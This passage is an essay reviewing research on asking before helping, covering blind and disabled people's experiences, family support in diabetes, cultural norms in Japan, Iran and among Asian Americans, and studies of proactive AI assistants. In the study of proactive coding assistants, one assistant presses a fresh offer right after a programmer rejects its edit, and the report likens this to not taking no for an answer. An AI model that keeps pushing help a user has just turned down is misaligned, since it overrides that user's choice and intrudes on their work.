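This is a problem for asking as well as for acting, because the ask-or-act inequality assumes truthful answers. A helper learns more from an offer that is easy to turn down. NC State University, drawing on interviews with people with visual impairments, advises making offers direct and specific. One offer RNIB suggests is "Shall I read out the bus number for you?", which someone can decline without discussing what she can and can't do.

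### What goes wrong

Interviews and personal accounts describe the complaints in more detail. The communication researchers Dawn Braithwaite and Nancy Eckstein interviewed 30 disabled people for *How People with Disabilities Communicatively Manage Assistance* (2003). Heaslip interviewed 12 people with visual impairments in Canada for *Keep your hands to yourself and use your words* (2024), asking what had helped or hindered them when sighted people stepped in unasked. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova spoke to six disabled people in Britain for an hour each.

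Some complaints are about physical danger. A blind writer on the website The Mighty (2017) explains that when someone pulls her along, she can't use her cane properly to find steps, uneven pavement and other obstacles, so she may fall or walk into something. One woman held on so tightly that she left a bruise. Sarah Maculans, a student who uses a cane, told the Australian charity Guide Dogs SA/NT about a man who got out of his car mid-road and walked into the path of other drivers so that she could cross, which put all of them at risk. Being pulled is also disorientating. Strangers took an acquaintance of the man with severe sight loss across roads that the acquaintance hadn't wanted to cross, which leaves a blind person on the wrong side of the road and possibly unsure where they are.

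Other complaints are about losing control. Consent was one of the main themes in Heaslip's interviews, along with helpers' assumptions and whether they show courtesy and respect. Maculans says that some people keep insisting after she tells them she is okay. A blind woman writing for BlindNewWorld objects to people grabbing her or her guide dog. She says she can speak for herself, and also objects to a woman who defended her rights without being asked.

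Some reports also describe humiliation. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova report from the earlier interviews that help could feel threatening when the helper treated the person like a child, or made a "big deal" of it and drew attention. Some of the visually impaired people in the NC State research joke at their own expense to make encounters less awkward, so the person receiving help may also have to put others at ease.

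Finally, the wrong help can waste time. One woman with a mostly invisible disability described men on the train who take her bag while they are still offering to help with it, before she can answer. They put it somewhere high, and if they get off before she does, she has to find someone else to get it down.

These accounts don't show how often such things happen. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova recruited through social media and disability organisations, which they acknowledge may have attracted people who are more politically active than most. Their participants also relied on memory, and a person is more likely to remember a stranger dragging her across a road than twenty offers that went smoothly. A study's questions can also select for one kind of story. In *How adults with cerebral palsy successfully confront and cope with ableism*, participants gave 23 examples of successfully confronting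 people who had treated them as helpless, patronised them or intruded on their privacy, but these examples don't show how often confronting people fails.

The claim about canes depends less on who reports it. A cane user detects a step by touching it with the cane, and she will miss some steps if someone is dragging her along, however she feels about the help.

### Offers that people wanted

The same people often want more offers. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova's participants generally preferred being offered help to having to ask for it, and usually needed the help. One participant, a wheelchair user, said he wants help about 70% of the time when someone offers. He would like more people to approach him, because asking every day makes him feel he is inconveniencing people.

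If he is right about the 70%, strangers should offer help more often, but they still shouldn't start pushing his chair without asking. With a 30% chance that the help is unwanted, a 10-second question is worth asking whenever a wrong guess would waste more than about 33 seconds.

Waiting for a request can also do harm that no helper sees. The woman whose bag ended up on the high shelf stays out of a busy coffee shop if there is no free table near the counter, because she can't carry her order far and doesn't expect anyone to offer help. To ask for it, she would have to explain a disability that people can't see.

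Braithwaite and Eckstein's interviewees were less keen on offers, and preferred to ask for help or to accept it when they clearly needed it. Murdoch and Lessner Listiakova suggest one reason for the difference is that four of their six participants rarely got offers. People who get many offers a day may well feel differently about them.

Blind people disagree about unasked offers of help, though nobody in these accounts defends grabbing a blind person. Peggy Shoel, in an article for the American Council of the Blind, criticises members of blind chat groups who take any unasked offer as a sign that the sighted person thinks them helpless. The woman writing for BlindNewWorld asks people never to hesitate to offer, as long as they respect her "No thanks".

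### Diabetes and the family

Relatives know much more than strangers and keep helping for years. For *Intrusive social support among Black and White individuals with type 2 diabetes* (2023), Naqvi, Liu and colleagues interviewed 16 Black and 16 White Americans about the help they got from family and close friends. Both groups generally liked emotional support they hadn't asked for, such as praise for exercising.

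Unasked practical help and advice got mixed reactions. One man's wife sometimes cooked a healthier dinner without telling him first. He wouldn't call this helpful or unhelpful, though he was glad to have tried new foods. People mostly liked it when relatives did things they could have done themselves. One man's wife prepares his medicines, and he sees this as part of how they divide the chores. The experiments on taking over might lead us to expect him to feel less competent, but nobody has told him that he can't manage.

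Both groups generally disliked being told what to do, even when it was useful. A 71-year-old man said his wife had "insisted" that he see a dietician and told him not to eat certain things. He sometimes didn't like it, but he listened, and he pointed out that he still has his feet, his hands and his sight. This is the best case in the interviews for pressing help on someone who doesn't want it, but it doesn't support overriding him, because he could have refused to go. Mill would have allowed the wife to insist as she did.

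Another participant's friend bought her diet drinks when she had asked for ordinary ones. The participant saw this as concern and wouldn't call it a restriction.

Being asked a question doesn't always make people feel free to choose. One woman imagined her husband telling her in the supermarket that something had 55 carbs and asking if she was sure she wanted to buy it. Naqvi and colleagues interpreted this as criticism phrased as a question. The question leaves the decision to her but does little to protect her face.

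Some Black participants found controlling help more acceptable when they knew it came from love. One man said his family talked to him like "a little kid", and that this was good because it showed they cared. White participants tended to dislike help that limited their choices even when they knew the motive was loving. We can't confidently attribute this difference to race, because the Black participants were also about eight years younger on average and had lower incomes, and fewer of them had finished college (seven, compared with fifteen White participants). Almost everyone said that nobody restricted them, so most answers about restrictions were guesses about how being restricted would feel.

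Participants also needed at least one person close to them who supported them with their diabetes, so the study may have missed people whose relatives only nag. The interviews covered how participants felt about the help, but the study didn't measure whether it improved their blood sugar. The man with the insistent wife may be right that she saved his feet, but he might have looked after himself anyway.

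### If the helper felt no embarrassment and spent no effort

If helpers felt no embarrassment and helping took them no effort, some of these complaints would disappear, but only ones about getting too little help. The wheelchair user couldn't inconvenience such a helper. He thinks some strangers hold back because they are afraid of offending him or being blamed if something goes wrong, and those fears wouldn't stop this helper. It also wouldn't ignore a request because it was in a hurry.

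Most complaints about unwanted or badly given help would remain. The cane would still miss the step, and the bag would still be on the high shelf. A helper who knew enough could avoid these mistakes without asking, for instance by putting the bag within its owner's reach, so these complaints support asking only as a way to get information.

Humiliation would be less of a problem in one way, because people could refuse help without hurting the helper's feelings. But onlookers could still stare, and a helper who never felt embarrassed might be quicker to make a scene.

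The complaint about control would remain even if the helper knew everything. One of the women with diabetes said that relatives who tried to manage things for her would annoy her even though they cared, and that if she were to "crash and burn", she would need to deal with the consequences herself. She would rather make her own mistakes. But another woman in the study, whose best friend constantly nags her about her blood sugar readings, sometimes wishes the friend would forget about them, yet thinks she would never remember them without the reminders. A helper who treated both women the same way would fail one of them, and the simplest way to find out what each wants is to ask.

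## Comparisons across cultures

Those two women live in the same country, and people brought up with different customs might disagree even more about when a helper should ask. Comparing cultures could therefore test whether ask-first norms reflect facts about human welfare. If they do, people everywhere should do better when helpers ask. If the norms are local manners, people should benefit from being asked only where asking is the custom.

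This test can mislead because welfare can depend on what people expect. Suppose that friends in one town always ask before helping, while friends in another pride themselves on not needing to. A woman in the first town may feel insulted if a friend lets himself in and cleans her kitchen. A woman in the second may feel hurt if he asks whether she'd like it cleaned, because she thinks he is hoping she'll say no. Both really do feel worse, even if only because of local custom. Even in the diabetes study, some people minded controlling help less when they knew it came from love. So the benefit of asking could vary with custom and still be real, and a helper who moved to the first town would have good reason to start asking.

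Customs can also differ because circumstances do. A helper learns little by asking if he already knows what the other person wants, or if people in his culture seldom answer frankly, so the information explanation predicts some variation too. Finding the same benefit in every culture wouldn't show which explanation is right either, since Brown and Levinson think concern for face is universal.

### Having to ask

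Mojaverian and Kim (2013), in *Interpreting a Helping Hand*, compared how Asian Americans and European Americans respond to requested and unasked help. Mojaverian (2014), in *Helping to Inspire*, describes both experiments. In the first, participants did a stressful task in a laboratory. Some could ask another participant for help, who was actually working with the researchers and posing as a maths student. Others got help before they could ask. Asian Americans who got unasked help felt better, found the task less stressful and thought more highly of their academic ability than those who had to ask. European Americans did not clearly benefit from being able to ask.

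In the second experiment, people read about problems such as struggling to live within their income. They imagined either asking their sister for advice or getting it from her without asking. Asian Americans again expected to feel better if they got the advice without asking, while European Americans' answers didn't differ significantly between the two situations.

These results fit the view that the norms are local manners, but neither experiment included a helper who asked first. Asian Americans did worse when they had to make a request, and an offer such as "Would you like a hand?" would spare them that. The findings therefore give helpers a reason not to wait for requests, but don't show that they should act without asking. An offer might feel as good as unasked help, or it might feel nearly as awkward as a request, because saying yes also means admitting a need.

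Mojaverian then looked at how people judge help they see others receive. 75 Asian American and 100 European American students read about a student who was stuck on two questions. A teaching assistant gave her the same advice either after she raised her hand or without being asked. On a seven-point scale, Asian Americans rated the assistant's effectiveness at 6.07 when the help was unasked and 5.24 when it was requested. European Americans gave almost identical ratings of 5.77 and 5.79, but they rated the student as less motivated when she hadn't asked (4.64) than when she had (5.66).

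A further experiment tested how help on one task affected students' work on a second, related task. On the first task, students could ask for help, were given help without asking, or had no help. Both groups produced their most creative and complex work when they had been able to ask, although Mojaverian had expected Asian Americans to do better on the second task after help they hadn't asked for.

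If that result holds up, people's feelings about unasked help depend on their culture, but the help's effect on their later work may not. This partly supports Mill's idea that people develop their abilities by making their own choices, including the choice to get help. But it is only one experiment, and students who could ask for help may have done better partly because they spent longer trying on their own.

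### Why people avoid asking

Preparing to ask for help can itself be stressful. In *Cultural Differences in the Impact of Social Support*, Taylor, Welch and colleagues gave 81 students two stressful tasks: counting backwards aloud from 2,083 in steps of 13 while the experimenter hurried them, and then giving a speech. Before the tasks, each student wrote either a letter asking someone close to them for advice and support, a description of a group they were close to, or a description of campus landmarks.

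The table shows average changes in distress and cortisol, a stress hormone. Distress is in standardised units and cortisol is on a logarithmic scale. Higher numbers mean more stress.

| What students wrote | Distress: Asian and Asian American | Distress: European American | Cortisol: Asian and Asian American | Cortisol: European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter asking for support | 0.63 | −0.44 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
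| About a close group | −0.28 | 0.12 | −0.13 | 0.40 |
| About campus landmarks | −0.19 | 0.16 | −0.17 | −0.05 |

Asian and Asian American students showed more stress after writing the letter, as measured by both distress and cortisol. Among European Americans, the differences in distress could easily be due to chance, and the letter didn't lower cortisol compared with writing about landmarks. Each combination of background and writing task had only about 13 students, and several of the comparisons were borderline. Nobody received any help, requested or unasked, so the experiment shows at most that the thought of asking can be unpleasant.

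*Culture and Social Support* (Kim, Sherman and Taylor, 2008) reviews two studies that tested three explanations for why Asian Americans seek less help than European Americans. Asian Americans were more likely to say that others would help them unasked, that they wanted to be independent, and that asking might damage their relationships. Only the concern about relationships, which included worries about losing face and burdening others, accounted for the difference in how much help the two groups sought.

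Kim and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a hidden camera filmed couples while one partner prepared a speech and the other worked on a puzzle. Asian Americans asked their partner for more help when the partner's puzzle was easy than when it was hard, while European Americans asked equally often either way. This fits the idea that people hold back to spare the helper effort. A helper who waits for a request may therefore hear nothing from someone who needs help but thinks the helper is busy.

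Helpers may also have feelings about being asked. In *Did you really need to ask?*, Lawley, Willett and colleagues (2019) had 79 students in Singapore and 88 in the United States recall two days episode by episode. The students had given support in 735 episodes, and the recipient had asked for it in 27% of them. That share didn't differ reliably between the countries.

Lawley and colleagues found that the more requested advice Americans gave, the more embarrassed and irritated they felt, although the researchers had expected Americans to feel better about giving help that someone had requested. In Singapore, people felt less embarrassed and irritated the more requested advice they gave. Unrequested advice was not linked to negative feelings in either country.

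These results are some evidence against the idea that Americans wait for requests because waiting makes helping more comfortable for the helper. But the students reported only about four episodes of support each, and Lawley and colleagues call their findings tentative. Americans may also have given the most advice about the most exasperating problems.

### When Japanese people hold back

Countries also differ in how readily people help others. In one international survey, 72% of Americans said they had helped a stranger in the past month, while Japan ranked 142nd out of 144 countries for helping strangers. Niiya and colleagues ran four studies to find out why.

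In the first comparison, people explained why they would walk past a stranger who had tripped. As their first reason, 36.5% of Japanese respondents and 18.6% of Americans mentioned the stranger's needs, for example that help might be unwelcome. Few people in either country began with the burden or risk to themselves (9.8% in Japan and 2.3% in the United States). Americans more often mentioned something about the stranger, such as looking dirty, or something about themselves, such as being lazy.

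The second study tested this difference without asking for reasons. Niiya and colleagues asked 598 Americans and 1,590 Japanese to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to offer their seat to a woman who might be pregnant, and to help someone squatting by the road who might be sick. They varied the chance that the woman was pregnant or the other person was sick from 10% to 100%.

| Situation | Chance of need | United States | Japan |
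|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly pregnant woman | 10% | 3.01 | 2.49 |
| Possibly pregnant woman | 100% | 4.54 | 4.43 |
| Possibly sick person | 10% | 2.77 | 2.46 |
| Possibly sick person | 70% | 3.68 | 3.71 |
| Possibly sick person | 100% | 4.05 | 4.29 |

The gap nearly closed for the pregnant woman and reversed for the sick person, which is hard to explain if Japanese respondents only minded the effort more. In the ask-or-act model, helping at once instead of doing nothing is worth pB − (1 − p)L − e. If only e differed between the countries, the gap would be the same at every level of certainty. If Japanese respondents gave more weight to L, the loss from unwanted help, the gap would be proportional to 1 − p and disappear when the need was certain. The ratings are much closer to the second pattern. The seat ratings are near the top of the scale when pregnancy is certain, which could have narrowed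 the gap, but that can't explain the reversal for the sick person.

The same pattern could arise if Japanese respondents were worried about embarrassing themselves, because an unwanted offer can embarrass the helper too. The third study, with 397 Americans and 399 Japanese, is some evidence against this. When a lost tourist asked for directions, the two groups were about equally willing to help. When a stranger had fallen or was struggling with luggage but hadn't asked for help, Japanese respondents were less willing than Americans. They also saw less need for help, which partly explained the difference. They expected less personal benefit from helping than Americans did, but no more harm, and neither expectation explained the difference in willingness. However, giving directions differs from lifting luggage in many ways besides how clear the need is.

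In the fourth study, 202 Americans and 204 Japanese imagined they had already helped a stranger. Japanese respondents were less likely to call their action helping, and less willing to do it again, even when they read that it had turned out well. Uncertainty about whether the stranger needed help can't easily explain this, unless they doubted that the stranger's thanks were sincere. Such a doubt can be reasonable, as Dustin's thanks for the drink showed.

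People may also give reasons that make them look good, so the first study may partly show which excuses sound respectable in each country. Niiya and colleagues reply that few Japanese respondents mentioned burdens, and that Japanese participants in the fourth study felt more responsible for the results of their help than Americans did, but those answers could be flattering too. The ratings in the second study are better evidence because participants didn't have to justify not helping, though the situations they rated were still imagined.

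In the seat example, Japanese respondents were reluctant even to offer, which suggests that missing information wasn't their only obstacle, since they could have asked the stranger. An offer can do harm there because it tells a woman who isn't pregnant that she looks pregnant. In the ask-or-act inequality, v would be negative for her. Niiya and colleagues didn't separate asking from acting, and they suggest that later researchers find out whether people ask or act.

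They also describe a Japanese custom in which people keep their wishes to themselves out of consideration for others (*enryo*), who are supposed to guess those wishes (*sasshi*). This works when people share enough context, which strangers usually don't.

Friends and relatives should be better at guessing what someone needs, but they may hold back as well. In *Solicitation matters*, Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi asked 118 Japanese and 52 American students whether they would support someone close to them who had been through something very stressful. If the person hadn't asked for support, 33% of the Japanese students and 88.5% of the Americans said they would give it, but most students in both countries said they would if asked. The willingness to help when asked matches the eight-language recordings, in which speakers of every language usually helped once someone had signalled a need.

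But requests may be rare. In another survey by Hashimoto and colleagues, Japanese students recalled a stressful event in the life of someone close to them, and 73% said that person hadn't asked for support. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that each side may fear rejection, so one doesn't ask and the other doesn't offer. If so, waiting for a request leaves some people without help they would have liked, and the custom persists even though it doesn't benefit them.

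This is hard to reconcile with the idea that local customs match what is good for local people. If students in Japan respond to unasked help as Mojaverian and Kim's Asian Americans did, they would benefit from more of it, but their friends are unlikely to give it. They may respond differently, since growing up in the United States could change what people want from their friends. Hashimoto and colleagues also caution that the hesitation may be limited to young Japanese people.

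### Ritual offers and refusals

In Iran, both the offer and the reply can be part of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. For example, a host offers more food and the guest refuses, and they may repeat this two or three times before the guest accepts. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, give the example of a taxi driver who says "Be my guest this time" to a passenger, who is expected to insist on paying.

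A host may learn almost nothing from a guest's first refusal at dinner. Suppose that 60% of guests want more food, that 95% of those guests refuse the first offer out of politeness, and that everyone who is full always refuses. After the first "no", the chance that a guest wants more falls only from 60% to 59%. If just 10% of the guests who want more still refuse the third offer, a third "no" lowers the chance to 13%, so the host has to keep asking to learn what the guest wants.

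The first offer must therefore have some purpose other than finding out what the guest wants, such as showing respect, which makes it a clear case of asking first for reasons of face. It also shows that getting an honest answer can depend on a custom that an outsider doesn't know. A foreign host who accepts the first "no" will fail to feed most of his hungry guests.

People who grew up with taarof know better what to say. Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave 30 scenes to 33 people and compared their responses with what Persian custom calls for. In scenes that called for taarof, native Persian speakers gave the expected response 81.8% of the time, heritage speakers 60.0%, and non-Iranians 42.3%. Even native speakers departed from the expected response nearly one time in five, though these figures are rough because each group had only 11 people.

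The rule is difficult partly because it changes with the situation. An employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, the executive could seem disrespectful by declining.

Taarof doesn't mean helpers can always ignore refusals. In the dinner example, a host who assumes that every "no" is merely polite will be wrong about 41% of guests who refuse once and about 87% of those who refuse three times.

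## Studies in which the helper is a machine

A chatbot has no face to lose when someone turns down its help, and offering again takes almost no effort. If ask-first norms only save face and spare helpers effort, unasked help from a machine should bother people less than the same help from a colleague, and people should gain little from having the machine ask first. Experiments with machine helpers can test this only in part, because the person being helped can still lose face.

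### The same offer from a colleague and a chatbot

In their first experiment, Harari and Amir had 761 American full-time workers imagine that they were preparing a presentation for a client. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor. Workers either asked for help or got a message that began "Hey, let me help you with this" and invited them to upload their data. In the second experiment, 571 workers imagined an assistant called PPointAI inside PowerPoint. Both experiments measured self-threat and willingness to accept the help on scales from 1 to 7.

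| Helper | How the help began | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Requested | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Unasked | 2.83 | 5.46 |
| ChatGPT | Requested | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Unasked | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PPointAI | Requested | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PPointAI | Offered, waiting for a yes | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI | Provided without asking | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Self-threat was 1.00 point higher for unasked help than for requested help when the helper was a colleague, but only 0.33 points higher when it was ChatGPT. Most of that 0.67-point difference (0.54 points) arose because requested help was more threatening from ChatGPT than from the colleague. Unasked help was only 0.13 points less threatening from ChatGPT, which could easily be chance. The smaller gap for ChatGPT therefore gives little support to the view that a machine, which has no face to lose or effort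 to save, can drop the ask-first norms.

Harari and Amir suggest that people are more comfortable accepting help from a colleague than from ChatGPT because they can return a colleague's favour. Alternatively, workers may have thought using ChatGPT would look bad. Two of the five statements on the self-threat scale are about losing status, and the others are about competence, ability and anxiety. Because the scale mixes self-doubt with concern for face, the results could still be explained by the view that the norms protect the recipient's face.

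The threat was also mild. Every average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the typical worker disagreed that the help was threatening, even when they hadn't asked for it. Most were still willing to accept it.

### When the program asks first

The second experiment compares offering help with giving it unasked, which most studies of human helpers don't do. One version of PPointAI proposed working on some ideas and added, "Would you like me to proceed?" The other said it had taken the liberty of helping and attached a draft presentation. Both versions were more threatening than requested help, and there was no reliable difference between them.

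The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. With about 190 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of asking was roughly 0.18 points less threat to 0.36 points more. Providing the draft raised self-threat by 0.37 points compared with requested help, so asking could have removed anywhere from none to half of that increase. Workers were slightly less willing to accept the help when PPointAI asked, but that difference could also be due to chance.

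Measured by self-threat, then, the value of being asked (v in the ask-or-act inequality) was close to zero. But the scale has no statement about control, which asking might also protect. The unasked help was also easy to ignore, because a draft attached to a message leaves the worker's own slides unchanged and the worker still decides what to present. If PPointAI had overwritten the slides, asking might have mattered much more.

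Participants were reacting to a few sentences about an imaginary afternoon. Harari and Amir point out that real assistants have a history with their users, and that people may not do what they say they would.

Taken at face value, the results support waiting for a request more than they support asking first. In the first experiment, even ChatGPT's unasked help was an offer, because ChatGPT couldn't start until the worker uploaded the data. People seem to have reacted to the suggestion that they needed help, and an offer suggests that as clearly as a finished draft does.

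### Helpers that are better at the job

In *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (2024), Diebel, Goutier and colleagues gave 92 people a similar scene about programming. They imagined writing code for a new feature more slowly than usual, until an assistant called CoCreator took over. In the scene, 45 of them asked it to take over. CoCreator messaged the other 47 to say that they were taking longer than usual and to offer to do it. Both groups had to type YES before it started, and neither could review the finished code.

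On seven-point scales, participants rated their loss of confidence in their own competence at 4.21 with unasked help and 3.45 with requested help. They rated their satisfaction with CoCreator at 3.14 with unasked help and 4.23 with requested help. The difference in confidence was only just statistically significant, and it may have come more from the program telling people they were slow than from its offer of help.

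The unasked offer made people 1.64 points less inclined to use CoCreator. When Diebel and colleagues adjusted for lost confidence, the effect was still 1.41 points, so about six-sevenths of it must have some other source. People may have disliked having a program watch how fast they worked, or handing over a job they hadn't thought of handing over, but the study didn't test either explanation.

The effect on confidence was larger for people who rated their knowledge of AI higher, increasing by 0.70 points for each extra point on a seven-point scale. (Harari and Amir describe this as an effect of how much the AI knows, but the questions were about the user's knowledge.) Familiarity with AI evidently doesn't necessarily make unasked help easier to take.

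The same group of researchers ran two related experiments. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) reports that, among 199 software developers, unasked help from a program increased self-threat and made them less willing to accept the help, but only when the program was better at the job than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 135 people in which unasked help was more threatening when the task mattered more to a person's identity.

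Developers felt threatened only by the more capable program, which counts against the argument that a capable AI can stop asking. In studies of human helpers at work, unasked help similarly threatened people more when it came from someone above them. But hardly anyone feels belittled by a calculator, so the threat may fade for skills that people stop expecting of themselves.

### Less fear of being judged

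Other experiments find that people are more comfortable with a machine. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (2026), Raveendhran and Foulk ran six studies of emotional support after a minor unpleasant event, with 3,341 employed Americans. In the first, 600 people imagined arriving late for work and heard a recording of a supervisor being rude to them. They wrote about it to either a coworker or an AI system, and everyone then heard the same recorded supportive reply.

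People who thought the reply came from an AI were less afraid that the helper would think badly of them than people who thought it came from a coworker (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale). They also reported less anxiety, stress and negative feeling. The second study, with 1,099 people, added a stranger from a support hotline. Fear of judgement was 2.80 with the AI, 3.12 with the stranger and 3.21 with the coworker, so the AI's lack of a work connection to them doesn't fully explain its advantage.

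In the third study, 448 people described a real bad encounter and got a live reply from either another participant or GPT-3.5, now a very old model. Fear of judgement was again lower with the AI (1.39, against 1.74), but this time, in the only live test of mood, the two groups didn't differ in anxiety, stress or negative feeling. Raveendhran and Foulk had expected this, because the replies varied in quality. They report that people who feared judgement less also felt better, so the human replies may have had some other advantage that made up for the extra fear.

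In three further studies, people rated the support they received. In two of these, everyone chatted with the same AI, but the researchers told some people that it was a trained human. Those who knew it was an AI were more likely to find it more empathetic than they had expected. Only one of the two studies measured effectiveness, and in that study they also rated the support as more effective (3.00, against 2.59).

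Participants in these studies described their trouble first and knew that a reply was coming, so the studies don't show that people welcome unasked help from a machine. They are closer to studies of requested help, which makes them look inconsistent with Harari and Amir's study, in which workers felt more threatened by help they had requested from ChatGPT than by help from Taylor.

The two sets of results are consistent if losing face with the helper differs from doubting oneself. Raveendhran and Foulk asked whether people worried about what the helper thought of them. Harari and Amir asked, among other things, whether the helper made people question their own competence. A machine can reduce the first worry without affecting the second. The tasks also differ, since needing comfort after someone is rude to you reveals little about your ability, while needing help with your job may reveal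 a lot.

### Machines that seem human

The relief from judgement depends partly on how the machine looks and talks. *Robots do not judge* (Holthöwer and van Doorn, 2022) reports five studies in laboratories, online and in the field. People felt less judged by a robot than by a human when, for example, they had to get medication for a sexually transmitted disease or were confronted with their own mistake. When the robot was very humanlike, some of the feeling of being judged returned.

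Shopping experiments point the same way. The psychology news site PsyPost describes one in which 386 students chose between an online shop with a human agent and one with a chatbot. They preferred the chatbot for diarrhoea medicine and the human for hay fever medicine. In another, people who worried more about the impression they made were more likely to think a humanlike chatbot had feelings, even though they knew it was a program. In Fast Company (2025), the researchers advise companies not to make chatbots humanlike by default.

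Embarrassment in front of a program can also affect how well people do. According to *Don't Want to Look Dumb?*, an article in *Psychological Science*, people who see asking for help as a sign of incompetence asked for less help from a humanlike computer helper than from a plain one, and this lowered their scores. Other people's scores didn't depend on which helper they had.

Users can therefore feel observed even by a program that has no standing. The assistants in the workplace experiments sent chatty messages that began "Hey", and their tone may have caused some of the threat. Researchers could test this by comparing the message from PPointAI with a plain button labelled "Draft slides from this data".

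### Mentors that step in or wait

People's reactions to written scenes don't show whether they do better when a machine takes the initiative. *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a summary by the Technical University of Munich, describes an experiment in which 81 people learned about Bayes' theorem from a 14-minute video with an AI mentor beside it. The mentor waited for questions from some participants, while for the rest it also started conversations, mostly at the beginning of a new chapter, but not if the learner had just been talking to it.

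When the mentor waited, 14 of 44 learners (31.8%) never used it, compared with 3 of 37 (8.1%) when it stepped in. Learners exchanged an average of 10.51 messages with the mentor that stepped in and 2.89 with the one that waited. Those whose mentor stepped in also tried more answers and accepted more help.

The extra conversation didn't clearly improve learning. Both groups scored better after the video than before, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. But an experiment this size would probably miss an advantage smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations, so there could still be a useful benefit. Learners whose mentor waited felt they had more choice and control.

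Since the helper was a program, the drop in felt control can't come from a wish to protect the helper's feelings. This gives some support to the idea that taking the initiative away from people affects them even without social awkwardness. But the experiment doesn't show that asking permission would have prevented the drop, because the mentor that stepped in didn't first ask whether learners wanted prompts.

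When people control their own requests, the danger is instead that they ask for too much help. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes research on chess students who could get AI help whenever they wanted. They relied on it so much that they learned less, and they used it more over time even though they knew this. The researchers think help on demand cut short the struggle through which people learn.

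An AI that answered every request and never stepped in unasked would have followed both the ask-first norm and the deference norm while these students' chess suffered. With a human coach, some of them would probably have asked less often, out of embarrassment or because the coach's patience was limited. If so, concern for face sometimes protects people's skills by accident, and they lose that protection when the helper doesn't tire or judge them.

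### Assistants in real use

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied unrequested help during ordinary work. Professional programmers used a code editor for five days while an assistant offered to suggest improvements. The researchers recorded 229 offers, which the programmers could open, close or ignore.

| When the assistant offered | Offers | Opened | Closed | Ignored |
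|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the programmer saved a finished set of changes | 155 | 52% | – | – |
| After the programmer gave the AI an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% | 23% | 31% |
| After the programmer rejected an edit by the AI | 39 | 31% | 62% | – |

In the last row, the assistant offers more help immediately after a programmer rejects its edit, which is a mild case of not taking no for an answer. One participant said it felt "like advertisement". Rejecting one edit doesn't mean refusing all help, and some programmers welcomed the second offer, but most closed it.

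In an earlier round with seven programmers, the assistant opened its chat panel by itself. The programmers found this intrusive and wanted to confirm first, so Kuo and colleagues added a small notice that people could click or ignore. This is better evidence for asking than the PPointAI experiment is against it, because these programmers were using the software. It also suggests a different reason for asking, one that has little to do with self-image, because a panel that opens by itself takes over the screen and breaks concentration. Even so, one later participant wanted the assistant to move straight to the chat "without even asking me".

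Programmers took an average of 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion when the assistant had started the chat, and 101 seconds when they had started it themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. The suggestions may also have been simpler, or the programmers may have read them less carefully. Two-thirds said the unrequested suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% rated them as reliable. The number of computers running the assistant fell from 18 to 8 by the fifth day, so the steady response rates over the week may partly reflect who kept using it.

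In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), Zhang, Davis and colleagues gave 16 people a text editor to use for a week. Before writing, users created AI "partners" and set what each should help with and when it could step in, for example when a claim lacked evidence. When a partner stepped in, a small tag appeared beside the text, and users could open it or keep typing.

Users ignored 58% of the 1,100 suggestions. They read another 20% for ideas, and in the remaining 22% of cases they asked the AI to change the text and usually kept the result. They ignored 64% of the suggestions that followed a pause in typing, but only 35% of those that followed the user selecting some text. Selecting text is much closer to a request. A writer who pauses may be stuck or may be thinking, so a pause is an unclear sign that help is wanted, as it was with the woman at the kerb.

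These writers ignored most of the suggestions but rated their satisfaction at 8.2 out of 10, and it rose by about a third of a point with each session. Ignoring a tag took almost no effort and offended nobody, whereas a human helper would soon stop making suggestions that were mostly ignored. The writers had also agreed beforehand to this kind of help, so the study supports getting general permission in advance more than it supports helping without permission. It had no comparison group and didn't test whether the writing improved.

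Questions can be unwelcome too. In *ProAgent* (2025), 20 people evaluated an assistant that used sensors to work out what they might need in daily life. They preferred specific, useful help to generic questions and broad suggestions. Nine in ten had never used an assistant that took the initiative, so most were giving first impressions.

Whether people accept a machine's proposal is a poor measure of what they want. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined 395 proposals that chatbots made in real conversations about how to proceed. Users explicitly agreed to 7% without conditions. In 41% of cases they carried on in line with the proposal without saying they agreed, and in 24% they didn't take it up. Some of those who carried on may have agreed, but others may not have noticed that there was anything to agree to.

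The writers interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) often kept AI suggestions they only loosely agreed with, because accepting them was easiest. People who refuse a program's help don't have to worry about causing a scene, as they would with a stranger, but accepting can still take less effort than objecting.

### Do users loosen control?

The largest body of data on real use comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose program Claude Code edits files and runs commands for programmers. By default it used to ask before each action, though users could turn this off. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

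Experienced users also interrupted the program more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work the program does between one user message and the next. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and intervening. The comparison is partly between different people, because anyone who disliked the program would have stopped using it long before the 750th session.

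Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the hardest tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while only 11% of stops were to get approval before acting. Most of its questions were therefore about what the user wanted or knew, which is the purpose of asking in the decision models. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, and cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

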